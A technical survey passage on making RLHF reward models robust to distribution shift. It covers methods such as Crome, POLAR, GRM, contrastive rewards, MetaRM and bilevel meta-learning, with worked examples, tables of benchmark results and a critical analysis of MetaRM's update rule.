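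The second rule treats even a rejected response as better than one written for another prompt. This can fail when the response from the other prompt is a refusal. If one user asks how to pick a lock and another how to forge a cheque, a polite refusal of the first request may suit the second as well, but the rule would still label a harmful answer to the second request as better than that refusal. It is unclear how often this matters. When another group retrained the method on UltraFeedback, safety accuracy fell by 2.8 points for a pairwise model and rose by 3.8 for a single-response one, though the rise was about the size of the variation between runs.

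### Editing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds training pairs in which the two responses differ mainly in one aspect of quality. The method, Crome, uses a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to identify five attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then worsens a chosen response or improves a rejected one on a single attribute, changing as little else as possible. In each pair, the better version is the positive example and the worse version is the negative.

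Crome also places pairs of responses under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. The two kinds of pair have different losses, both based on the reward gap:

- for a pair with a better response: −log σ(gap)
- for a tie: −½ · [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

The second loss is lowest, at log 2 or about 0.69, when the gap is zero. (The printed formula has the wrong sign here too, but the text makes the intention clear.)

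Suppose someone asks for 17 × 6. The chosen answer is correct and shows its steps, while the rejected one is short and wrong. Assume the chosen answer is 1 unit higher in both correctness and length, and the score is a weighted sum of the two, as in the earlier example with quality and length. To make an edited pair, the language model changes one digit in the chosen answer, which makes it wrong but keeps its length the same. To make a tie, it puts the original two answers under a question about the capital of Peru. Neither answers that question, but one is still longer.

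| Pair | Difference in correctness | Difference in length | Loss with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Loss with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Edited | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Tie | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The first weight is on correctness and the second on length. Both reward models fit the original pair equally well, but the one that relies on correctness fits the other two pairs better.

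The gap on the edited pair doesn't depend on length, so this pair only raises the weight on correctness. The original pair keeps raising both weights, and only the tie lowers the weight on length. This fits the experiments, in which every version of Crome with ties outperformed the version with edited pairs alone.

An edit rarely changes only one attribute. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and then the reward model again learns to favor length from the edited pair. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also place edited pairs under unrelated prompts. They prove that errors grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes, but the proof assumes that each edit changes only the intended attribute.

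Unlike the linear model in the example, a large network could learn to ignore length only when both responses are off topic. It would then satisfy the off-topic ties without correcting any on-topic ranking. On-topic ties would prevent this. Srivastava and colleagues also tried these, having the rejected response rewritten to match the chosen one in quality while keeping its original style. This version did best on reWordBench, the benchmark of altered wording, while off-topic ties did best on *RewardBench*. On-topic ties are harder to produce because the tie label is wrong if the rewritten response is still slightly worse.

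The next table compares single-response reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. All three started from UltraFeedback, so only the first column of results is in-distribution.

| Training data | UltraFeedback, held out | *RewardBench* | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| With re-pairing (Liu and colleagues) | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

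Crome slightly lowered accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs but raised it by 6 and 8 points elsewhere. A developer who checked only the held-out pairs would have seen no reason to use Crome. The small loss would be expected if the plain reward model had been using shortcuts that work on UltraFeedback.

Much of Crome's improvement on altered text seems to come from ranking the unaltered text better. From *RewardBench* to reWordBench, the accuracy of pairwise models fell by a relative 19.8% with Crome and 21.5% with the re-pairing method, so Crome is only a little more resistant to the alterations themselves.

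Some of the gain may also come from Gemini's knowledge, since the reward model learns what counts as an error from Gemini's edits. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker editor, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the pairwise model's lead over re-pairing on *RewardBench* shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6, so the editor's ability evidently matters.

They tested best-of-n sampling but didn't train a policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's picks beat those of the re-pairing method on 28% of prompts and lost on 14% at n = 4. At n = 32, Crome's picks won on 45% and lost on 22%. The ratio of wins to losses was about two to one both times, but there were fewer ties at n = 32.

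In a test on harmful prompts, choosing among more responses made the selected response more likely to be harmful under both reward models, though this overoptimisation was slower with Crome than with re-pairing. As the number of responses (n) increased from 2 to 32, the share of selected responses that were harmful rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome and from 32.5% to 41.7% with re-pairing.

### Recognising the policy behind a response

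*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, which pretrains a reward model to tell whether responses come from the same policy. Two responses from one policy form a positive pair, and two from different policies form a negative pair. The developer knows which model wrote each response, so this stage needs no human preferences.

Knowing that two policies differ doesn't tell a developer which is better. To turn the difference into a reward, the developer has to choose a target policy whose responses people want, then score each response higher the closer it is to the target's. The reward is then only as good as the target policy. The network might also identify policies by their habits, such as a frequent opening phrase, and reward responses that copy those habits.

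The paper claims that POLAR predicts preferences more accurately than much larger reward models on several tasks, and that it gives useful rewards for RLHF even in settings that may be outside its training domain. It also reports that performance improves with scale along a power law. If that holds up, POLAR has an advantage over methods that depend on labelled pairs, because developers can generate its training data in almost any quantity. The most important test here would be ranking two responses from a single policy, since POLAR's pretraining treats those as alike.

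### Keeping the network able to write text

A developer can also shape the representations without contrasting anything. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, propose the generalizable reward model (GRM). GRM keeps the language model's next-token layer, which developers normally discard, next to the new scoring layer, and both use the same representations. The total loss is

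(1 − α) · L_rm + α · L_text, with L_text = −log σ(c · log π(y_c | x)).

Here π(y_c | x) is the probability that the network's text layer assigns to the chosen response, α sets the balance between the losses, and c is a positive constant. For a long response, whose log probability is far below zero, L_text is roughly c times the ordinary SFT loss. So GRM learns to score responses while still being trained to generate the chosen ones.

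The scoring layer starts with random weights, so early in training its gradients can distort the pretrained features. Le and colleagues' penalty was also meant to protect these features. Freezing them would prevent any distortion, but Yang and colleagues found that this gave the least accurate reward models, so the features need some adjustment.

They also derive the text loss from a contest between the reward model and a policy trained to maximize its scores. The derivation ties scores and text probabilities to the same network more strictly than the practical version does, so it motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that the loss will work.

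The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and preference pairs from the large Unified-Feedback dataset. Two other datasets served as OOD tests: HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
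| 400,000 | Three plain models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Plain | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Three plain models combined | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

On both out-of-distribution datasets, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs was more accurate than the plain reward model trained on 400,000. On *RewardBench*, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GRM led the plain reward model by 10 points after training on 40,000 pairs (78.4 against 68.2), but by only about 1 point after 400,000. The smaller model's score on the reasoning part of the benchmark didn't improve with either amount of data.

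To study overoptimisation, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the average gold score rose by about 1.5 with a Mistral-based GRM and 0.5 with a plain reward model. Under PPO, the gold score began to fall early with the plain model but kept rising with GRM. GRM also still performed well when they randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. But the gold model also started from Mistral, so it may share features that GRM preserves and the plain reward model loses. Human judgements of the PPO policies would avoid that problem.

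### Contrastive rewards leave the reward model unchanged

The "contrastive rewards" of Shen and colleagues are easily mistaken for a way of training reward models. Before PPO begins, the SFT model writes k responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. During PPO, the policy's reward for a response y is its score minus the average of these baseline scores:

reward = r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σ_j r(x, y_j),

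with the usual KL penalty on top.

If the baseline responses to an easy prompt average 2.0, a new response that scores 2.3 gets a reward of 0.3. On a hard prompt with a baseline average of −1.0, a response that scores 0.1 gets a reward of 1.1. If the raw scores were used as rewards, the first response would get more, even though the second improves more on the SFT model's baseline.

The amount subtracted is the same for every response to a prompt, so it can't change how the reward model ranks those responses or which policy would be best with unlimited training. Shen and colleagues argue that contrastive rewards penalise uncertain scores and make training more robust to the reward model's mistakes. Since the best policy stays the same, any such benefit must come from how PPO reaches it, for example through less noisy updates.

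That benefit may still be worth having, because the policy improved even though the reward model's ranking accuracy stayed exactly the same. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new policy to an ordinary PPO policy in 21.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 10.7%, with ties in the rest. After people judged the cases that GPT-4 left undecided, the figures were 32.4% and 14.7%.

### What each method costs and which shift it addresses

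Of these methods, only Crome needs a language model to edit existing responses. It starts with about ten edited pairs for each original pair. Srivastava and colleagues then keep the pairs that are difficult for a plain reward model, which leaves a training set about 3.5 times the size of the original.

| Method | Data beyond the preference pairs | Compute | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned loss | None | 6–7 hours on 8 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model | New maths problems, with solutions from another model |
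| Re-pairing | None, since it reuses existing responses | Training on several times as many pairs | Responses in which length or format no longer goes with quality |
| Crome | Edited responses from a strong language model | 10–16 hours on 8 GPUs for 2 to 9 billion parameters, plus the editing | The same, and altered wording |
| POLAR | Responses from many known policies | A separate pretraining stage | New tasks and domains |
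| GRM | None | One model with a second output layer | New prompts and responses, especially when labels are scarce |
| Contrastive rewards | Several SFT responses to each PPO prompt | Writing and scoring those responses once | None, since the rankings don't change |

Policy shift gets the least direct testing. The goal-conditioned reward model scored another model's solutions, but that model had been trained on Mixtral's solutions, so the shift was probably mild. The GRM experiments did follow a policy through PPO, using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

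Some of these methods could use a new policy's responses without waiting for labels. Liu and colleagues' rules for off-topic responses require only a record of which prompt each response answers, so a developer could apply them to new samples in every round. This would train the reward model to ignore the new policy's typical length and format when neither response is relevant, but it would not train the model to identify the better of two relevant responses.

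## Meta-learning with unlabelled responses from the new distribution

Even without a preference label, two responses from a new policy provide some information, because they show how the policy's responses still differ. Suppose that after some PPO every response is long and polite, but some still contain factual errors. Among the old preference pairs, some differ mainly in length, some in tone and some in accuracy. If training concentrated on the pairs that differ in accuracy, the reward model would learn to separate the new responses by accuracy, and would learn from the old labels to score the accurate ones higher.

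MetaRM, Dou and colleagues' meta-learning method, is meant to find such pairs automatically. They published it as a preprint in 2024. The peer-reviewed version, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025), has the same algorithm and some extra experiments.

### The difference function

The developer samples k responses to one prompt from the new policy, and the reward model gives them the scores r_1 to r_k. The difference function J measures how far apart these scores are:

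J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|r_i − r_j|), summed over all pairs with i < j.

J sums over k(k − 1)/2 pairs of responses. Each term is σ(0) = 1/2 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. J is therefore at least (2/k²) · k(k − 1)/2 · 1/2 = (k − 1)/(2k) and always less than twice that, (k − 1)/k. It lies between 0.25 and 0.5 for two responses and between 0.4 and 0.8 for five, the number Dou and colleagues used, so values of J are comparable only for the same k.

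| Scores of five responses | J |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0.40 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.68 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.68 |

J differs from the average gap because σ flattens out as the gap grows. Widening a gap from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to its term in the sum, while widening it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Most of the gradient of J therefore comes from pairs of responses with nearly equal scores, and following it pushes the slightly higher-scoring response in each pair further ahead.

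### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of labelled preference pairs and a batch of prompts with k new responses each. The prompts in the two batches need not match. With θ for the reward model's parameters and L for the Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled batch, the step has four parts:

1. Compute J on the new responses, using the current parameters θ.
2. Take a trial step that raises J: θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
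3. Compute the preference loss L at θ′.
4. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original parameters: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′).

The algorithm then discards θ′ and starts the next step from the updated θ. The constant η sets the length of the trial step, and α is the ordinary learning rate. Dou and colleagues set both to 0.000005 and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for one pass over the preference pairs, with a batch size of 16 for each kind of data. The unlabelled responses came from the SFT model in the first round of RLHF and came from the previous round's policy in later rounds.

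The method needs more computation than ordinary training, though no new labels. If a batch of 16 means 16 prompts, each step processes 80 new responses and 32 labelled ones, for a total of 112, which is 3.5 times as many as in ordinary training. The developer also has to generate the new responses, which would come to about 800,000 per round with five for each of HH-RLHF's 161,000 training examples.

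### How MetaRM differs from MAML

The best-known method with a trial step of this kind is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. MAML trains on many tasks. For each task, it takes a gradient step on a few labelled examples, then measures the loss of the adapted parameters on other examples from the same task. It updates the starting parameters to reduce this loss. For a new task, the developer takes the same kind of step on a few examples from it and deploys the adapted parameters.

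MetaRM evaluates the loss on the old labels, L, at the adapted parameters θ′, which it reaches by taking a step that moves the scores of the new responses further apart. PPO uses the reward model at θ, without that step. A low L(θ′) therefore means that the reward model would still fit the old labels after such a step, but not that the scores of the new responses are already far apart at θ.

MAML's trial step uses labels from the new task, so it can correct mistakes on that task. The trial step in MetaRM uses only J, and all the labels come from the old distribution.

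A smaller difference between MetaRM and MAML is the gradient they use. Since θ′ depends on θ, the full gradient of L(θ′) with respect to θ is (I + ηH_J)∇L(θ′), where I is the identity matrix and H_J is the matrix of second derivatives of J. MetaRM omits the factor (I + ηH_J) and uses ∇L(θ′) alone, as does first-order MAML, a version of MAML that needs less compute.

### Which preference pairs gain weight

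Dou and colleagues explain MetaRM by approximating the loss after the trial step:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + η · ∇L(θ) · ∇J(θ).

They conclude that the update gives more weight to preference pairs where lowering the loss also raises J, and less to pairs where lowering the loss also lowers J. The opening example calls for this behaviour, but the printed algorithm gives more weight to the second kind of pair.

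The gradient in the fourth part of the step is simply ∇L evaluated at θ′, so one can expand it directly:

∇L(θ′) ≈ ∇L(θ) + η · H_L∇J(θ),

where H_L is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Dou and colleagues arrive at a different formula because they treat another matrix, the inverse of I + ηH_J, as a constant. To first order in η, that matrix cancels one of the two terms that they get by differentiating ∇L · ∇J. Their reading of the dot product also has a sign problem. ∇L points towards a higher loss, so when lowering the loss and raising J require similar changes to the parameters, the dot product is negative, whereas they describe it as greater in that case.

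In the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, each preference pair has the weight σ(−gap), the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong choice. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with confidence therefore has little weight. Some pairs help separation, meaning that widening their gap also raises J. The trial step raises J, so it also widens the gap of these pairs, at least if η is small, and their weight is lower at θ′ than at θ. For pairs that oppose separation, the same step narrows the gap and raises the weight.

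A linear example, which is not in either version of the paper, illustrates this. Suppose each representation has two features and the scoring layer has the weights w = (1, 0). The chosen and rejected representations differ by (1, 1) in one labelled pair and by (1, −1) in another. Both pairs have a reward gap of 1, so both have a weight of σ(−1) = 0.269. The new policy writes two responses to a prompt, and their representations differ by (0.2, 1), which gives a reward gap of 0.2. Training on the first labelled pair would widen this gap, and training on the second would narrow it.

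With k = 2, J is ½σ(0.2) and its gradient is 0.124 · (0.2, 1). With η = 4, a value large enough to make the effect visible, the trial step gives θ′ = (1.099, 0.495). At θ′, the helpful pair has a gap of 1.594, so its weight drops to 0.169, and the opposing pair has a gap of 0.604, so its weight rises to 0.353. The next table shows the result of one full update with α = 1 and the gradient averaged over the two labelled pairs.

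| Update | Weight of helpful pair | Weight of opposing pair | New w | Gap between the new responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | (1, 0) | 0.200 |
| Ordinary training | 0.269 | 0.269 | (1.269, 0) | 0.254 |
| MetaRM as printed | 0.169 | 0.353 | (1.261, −0.092) | 0.160 |
| MetaRM, but keeping the trial step | 0.169 | 0.353 | (1.360, 0.403) | 0.675 |

Ordinary training slightly widens the gap between the new responses, and MetaRM as printed narrows it. Restoring the matrix that MetaRM leaves out would barely help, giving a gap of 0.162. If the developer followed MAML and took one more separating step before deploying the reward model, the gap would be 0.68.

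The narrowing follows from the shape of the loss. When only the linear scoring layer trains, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, and the slope of a convex function along a line never decreases as one moves forward along that line. The trial step moves along ∇J, so

∇J · ∇L(θ′) ≥ ∇J · ∇L(θ).

A descent step that uses the gradient at θ′ therefore moves no further along ∇J than an ordinary step. This holds exactly for any η, and the step usually moves less far.

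Suppose the loss L is convex with a single minimum at θ*, which ordinary training would find. MetaRM converges only when ∇L(θ′) is zero, which requires θ′ = θ*. The parameters it deploys are then θ = θ* − η∇J(θ), which is one trial step short of the ordinary solution in the direction that increases separation.

The calculation is for a linear model, whereas Dou and colleagues trained a network with 7 billion parameters. In a deep network, the helpful pair's weight still falls if the trial step is small enough. But the direction in which each pair pushes the parameters also changes between θ and θ′, and the loss isn't convex, so the total effect on the new gaps could be positive or negative. The example therefore removes the paper's explanation for its measurements without refuting the measurements themselves.

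A developer could implement the original idea more directly by weighting each labelled pair according to the dot product between the gradient of its gap and ∇J, which shows whether learning from that pair would separate the new responses. In the linear example, the differences alone give a dot product of 1.2 for the helpful pair and −0.8 for the opposing one. Doubling the helpful pair's loss would make the ordinary update widen the new gap by 0.215 instead of 0.054. Computing a gradient for every pair takes a lot of computation in a large network, though it could be restricted to the scoring layer. Nobody seems to have tested this with MetaRM, so it's unclear whether the idea works better when pairs are weighted this way.

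### The size of the trial step and the released code

The trial step in the experiments was also very short. Since η equals α, it moves the parameters about as far as one step of ordinary training, assuming both use the same kind of update, and one pass over HH-RLHF takes about 10,000 steps. The trial step is even shorter if it uses the plain gradient, as printed, while the main update uses Adam, the usual optimiser, which scales up small gradients. The algorithm also discards each trial step, so these steps don't add up. The resulting reward model is therefore probably close to an ordinary one.

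Keeping the trial steps would make a large difference. An implementation could easily do this by mistake, subtracting the gradient from θ′ instead of from θ, because the program has to store the old parameters and restore them. Thousands of separating steps would then accumulate, and the scores of new responses would spread out much as intended. In the linear example, one such update increases the gap from 0.200 to 0.675. The peer-reviewed version calls the method an "alternating optimization", which would also describe this variant, but its algorithm and text both apply the gradient to the original θ.

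The code could settle which version produced the results. Dou and colleagues promised in the preprint to release it upon publication. *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), the Fudan group's public repository, has offered code for training reward models since January 2024. Its README lists two inputs for that code, a starting model and a preference dataset. Neither the README nor GitPedia's *MOSS RLHF*, a copy of it from June 2026, mentions MetaRM or unlabelled responses. The public instructions therefore don't show how to run MetaRM or which parameters it updates.

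Anyone who reimplements the method can check this with little compute by measuring J on a fixed set of new responses before and after a few hundred updates. The comparison needs three runs, one with the printed algorithm, one that keeps the trial step, and one with η set to zero, which is ordinary training. If the printed algorithm raises J no more than ordinary training does, it isn't working as intended.

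### Wider gaps in the wrong order

Suppose an implementation does raise J. Like any measure of separation, it is as high for a wrong ordering as for the right one.

The earlier two-feature example shows the harm this can do. With weights of 0.2 on quality and 0.8 on length, the better new response, which had 1 unit more quality but was half a unit shorter, trailed by 0.2. J is ½σ(0.2) = 0.275, the same as if the better response had led by 0.2. A separating step with η = 4 moves the weights to −0.30 on quality and 1.05 on length, and the better response now trails by 0.82. The reward model now prefers the worse response more strongly and penalises quality.

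The labelled pairs can correct the reward model only as far as they contain the relevant information. Quality and length rose by the same amount in every training pair, so each gradient of the preference loss raises the two weights equally. The trial step can change the size of that increase, but it cannot make the labels favour quality over length.

The printed algorithm does less damage here than the variant that works as intended. The labelled pair opposes the mistaken separation, so its weight rises from 0.269 to 0.320. After one update with α = 1, the better response trails by 0.04, compared with 0.07 after ordinary training. If the implementation keeps the trial step, the better response trails by 0.66. In a linear model, the printed version resists whatever separation J favours, which helps only when the reward model has the order wrong.

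Near-ties make this worse because J pushes hardest on responses with almost equal scores, which a reward model is most likely to have in the wrong order. Widening such a gap turns a nearly random ranking into a confident preference.

Many of a trained policy's responses may be near-ties. Dou and colleagues measured how similar each policy's responses were by adding a score for shared phrases to a score for similar meaning. A higher total means less variety.

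| Policy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| After ordinary PPO | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| After PPO with MetaRM | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The figures cover the whole test set, so they don't isolate responses to the same prompt. Still, the rise after PPO supports the less worrying explanation for shrinking reward gaps, that the responses have become more alike. To the extent that this is true, J is the wrong objective, because a good reward model should give similar scores to responses of similar quality, and maximising J discourages this.

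Spreading the scores out could still speed up PPO if a reward model ranks most new pairs correctly but gives the two responses in each pair very close scores, as the results of Razin and colleagues suggest. But a developer could get much of that benefit by multiplying every score by a constant or by lowering the KL penalty. MetaRM would need to improve the rankings to justify its extra computation, and a developer would need labels to check whether it has.

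### Measurements on the reward model

Dou and colleagues assess MetaRM's effect on reward models by measuring accuracy on the original data, the spread of scores on new responses, and the quality of policies trained on prompts from other datasets.

The preprint reports accuracy on the original validation set during reward-model training. The curves for the first three rounds of MetaRM stayed close to the curve for ordinary training, with what the preprint calls minor fluctuations, so the method doesn't seem to damage what the reward model learns from the old labels. A method that adapts without forgetting would produce this result, but so would one whose trial step was too short to matter. The curves also don't measure accuracy on new responses, since the validation pairs come from the original distribution.

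They also sampled responses to 1,000 prompts from the shifted policy and plotted the absolute differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With ordinary training, most differences lay between 0 and 0.2. With MetaRM, the distribution had a lower peak and a wider spread, both in iterative RLHF and in the test on other datasets.

How much the gaps widened depends on how the team scaled them. If the team divided each reward model's gaps by that model's own largest gap, a single outlier could make the model's other gaps look small. One model's gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 4.0 would become 0.05, 0.1 and 1, while another's gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would become 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The second model would look better at separating responses, although none of its gaps is wider than the first model's. If the team used the same divisor for every model, the plot does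 show wider gaps, but a reward model could produce them by multiplying all its scores by the same number.

The wider spread is also hard to explain with the printed algorithm, because its trial step is so short. The cause could be the scaling, an implementation that kept the trial steps, or something in deep networks that the linear calculation misses.

The third kind of evidence comes from trained policies. In round-by-round comparisons on HH-RLHF and summaries, the policies improved for three or four rounds and then got slightly worse. Dou and colleagues also ran tests with prompts from Oasst1 for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. They sampled the policy's responses to these prompts for the trial step and trained policies with PPO against the adapted reward model. The SFT model was trained on 52,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users.

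| Prompts | Opponent | MetaRM policy wins | Ties | MetaRM policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Ordinary PPO | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| Helpfulness | SFT model | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| Harmlessness | Ordinary PPO | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Harmlessness | SFT model | 52% | 35% | 13% |

The comparison with ordinary PPO matters more, because PPO with any decent reward model should beat the SFT model. The MetaRM policies led ordinary PPO by 21 points on helpfulness and 14 points on harmlessness. Each evaluation used 100 prompts, which gives standard errors of about 7 and 8 points respectively. The helpfulness lead is unlikely to be luck, and although the harmlessness lead could be, together they make a reasonable case that the MetaRM policies were better.

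GPT-4 appears to have judged these comparisons, since the team relied mainly on it after finding that it agreed with people in the earlier ones. Under the dialogue instructions printed in the preprint, GPT-4 had to assess the "potential harm" of two responses and then choose the better one. The preprint lists no separate instructions for helpfulness alongside these. If GPT-4 received the same instructions for the Oasst1 prompts, some of the wins on helpfulness may have gone to the more cautious response rather than the more useful one.

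The policy could also have improved without a better ranking, because MetaRM may have changed the scale of the scores and therefore the effective KL penalty. Ordinary PPO with a few other values of the penalty would have been a useful comparison.

Dou and colleagues varied the length of the trial step by repeating the comparisons on HH-RLHF and summaries with η at one fifth and at twice its usual value. Averaged over the three settings, the policy's win rates stayed within 2 points of the main results, whether GPT-4 or people judged the responses. They take this as a sign of stability. It could equally mean that the trial step contributes little and the gains come from another part of the procedure, such as training the policy for several rounds. Testing η = 0 would have distinguished between these explanations, because it would have removed only the trial step.

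Neither version of the paper includes, among its main results, ranking accuracy on labelled responses from the shifted policy, which would connect the other three measurements. The team could easily have approximated it by counting how many of the human-judged pairs in Oasst1 and PKU-SafeRLHF the ordinary and adapted reward models each ranked correctly. Those responses came from other sources, so this would have tested the shift in prompts better than the shift in policy. To test the policy shift, people would have had to compare a few hundred pairs of the policy's own responses, but they were already comparing responses from different policies for the win rates.

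Until someone makes that measurement, the evidence supports only the claim that policies trained with MetaRM did better than ordinary PPO policies on two sets of new prompts, in small tests by the method's designers. It doesn't establish that the reward model ranked the new responses more accurately.

### Later methods that adapt to the policy

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different method, also called MetaRM. This MetaRM is a second model that scores the critiques a generative reward model writes before giving its verdict. As reinforcement learning changes the critiques, the second model can become miscalibrated. At each training iteration, the researchers therefore update it on critiques from one part of the data, apparently the part with human feedback, before using it to score critiques for the rest.

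As in the Fudan method, the scoring model adapts before anyone relies on it. But if the first part of the data comes with human feedback, the update can learn from correct answers and reverse a wrong ranking, which J can do only by accident. The researchers also deploy the adapted parameters, as MAML does. Their method needs a continuing supply of feedback, although only for part of the data.

*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* addresses the mismatch between old preference data and a changing policy. Its method, MetaAPO, trains the policy on preferences and uses a small meta-learner to estimate the "alignment gap" and link the generation of new data to the progress of training. Because MetaAPO mainly changes which data the policy trains on, it could avoid the problem of stretching scores without labels. How well it works then depends on the quality of the preferences attached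 to the new samples.

*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses labelled preferences instead of unlabelled responses for the trial steps in meta-learning. The labels let a trial step favour the better response, rather than only widen the gap between the responses' scores.

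## Meta-learning across several labelled preference datasets

A developer may have labelled pairs from several domains, such as cookery and law, but none from the domain that matters. Meta-learning can use the old domains for practice by treating each in turn as new. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* applies this idea to the whole pipeline. To be more exact than the previous section, Jia's trial steps train a policy, not the reward model, and the preference labels are then used to test that policy.

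### Two nested loops

The inner loop trains a policy on ordinary text from one domain, for example answers to cookery questions. The reward model decides how much each text counts:

inner loss = −exp(r(x, y)/β) · log π(y | x).

Without the exponential, this would be plain supervised fine-tuning. β is again the strength of a KL penalty, but here it keeps the policy close to the domain's own text instead of the SFT model. With β = 1, a text that scores one point higher than another gets 2.7 times the weight. Jia tried values from 0.1, where the ratio is about 22,000, to 8, where it is 1.13, and larger values worked better.

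The outer loop takes a preference pair from the same domain and tests the policy on it:

outer loss = −log σ(log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log probabilities in place of scores. If the policy gives the chosen response three times the probability of the rejected one, the loss is 0.29.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training domain at random, and start the policy from a model fine-tuned on that domain's text.
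2. Take D steps on the inner loss, each on one text, without changing the reward model.
3. Draw a preference pair from the domain and compute the outer loss.
4. Change the reward model so that the same D steps would have produced a lower outer loss.

For a new domain, the developer freezes the reward model and trains a policy on that domain's text with the inner loss. This requires example responses from the new domain but no preference labels.

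### What the outer gradient computes

The reward model affects the outer loss only through the weights it gave to the texts in step 2, so the gradient must be backpropagated through all D steps. The resulting update raises a text's score if that text moved the policy towards favouring the chosen response, and lowers it if the text moved the policy away. The change is larger when the policy still favours the rejected response. A product of second-derivative matrices accounts for how later steps changed the effect of earlier ones.

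Suppose one step on text A raises the chosen response's lead in log probability by 0.5 (in units of the learning rate), and one step on text B lowers it by 0.3. When both texts have a weight of 1, the two steps together raise the lead by 0.2. If outer updates move the texts' scores from 0 to 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, then with β = 1 the weights become 1.65 and 0.61, and the same two steps raise the lead by 0.64.

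So the reward model never has to score the chosen and rejected responses themselves in the outer loss. It learns which texts are useful for training the policy, and a text can be useful either because it is good or because it corrects something the current policy does badly. *DreamPRM* (2025) does this kind of weighting explicitly but more coarsely. It learns one weight for each training dataset so that a reward model for reasoning steps does well on a separate, better-quality dataset.

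The policy also generates no responses during this training, so the reward model scores only existing text. The method therefore addresses a change of domain but not policy shift.

### Results on reviews and Reddit questions

Jia used Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model, for both the policy and the reward model, and saved compute by training only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. In one task, the policy continued Amazon reviews in a positive tone. Jia trained on three of four product categories and tested on the fourth. In the other task, the policy answered Reddit questions from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Jia divided the dataset's 18 subjects into six groups of three and kept one group at a time for testing.

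The policy's accuracy on preference pairs from the test domains was 0.86 for reviews and 0.75 for Reddit questions, clearly above the other methods. This accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher log probability per token, so it can't be compared with the ranking accuracies of reward models. The paper doesn't report the reward model's own accuracy. Jia also used the policy's accuracy on "the evaluation sets" to choose which reward model to keep. If those sets included pairs from the test domain, the reported figures are somewhat too high.

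The review task is a fairly easy test. "Positive" means much the same in a book review as in a kettle review, so the labelling standard stayed the same when the topic changed.

For the Reddit questions, GPT-4 compared each policy's answer with the answer people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the policy won.

| Test subjects | SFT | PPO, text from training subjects | PPO, text from test subjects | Bilevel method |
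|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia, anthropology, baking | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| Cars, cookery, medicine | 54.5 | 55.6 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Engineering, history, human resources | 54.0 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| Philosophy, physics, general science | 49.6 | 52.8 | 58.3 | 67.1 |
| Science fiction, social science, veterinary | 50.8 | 52.9 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Debate, simple explanations, law | 63.4 | 62.8 | 64.7 | 70.0 |

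The bilevel method beat the stronger PPO baseline by 3.5 to 10.7 points, with an average of 6.6. It was ahead in all 18 subjects, which is unlikely to be luck, though its lead was less than 2 points in four of them.

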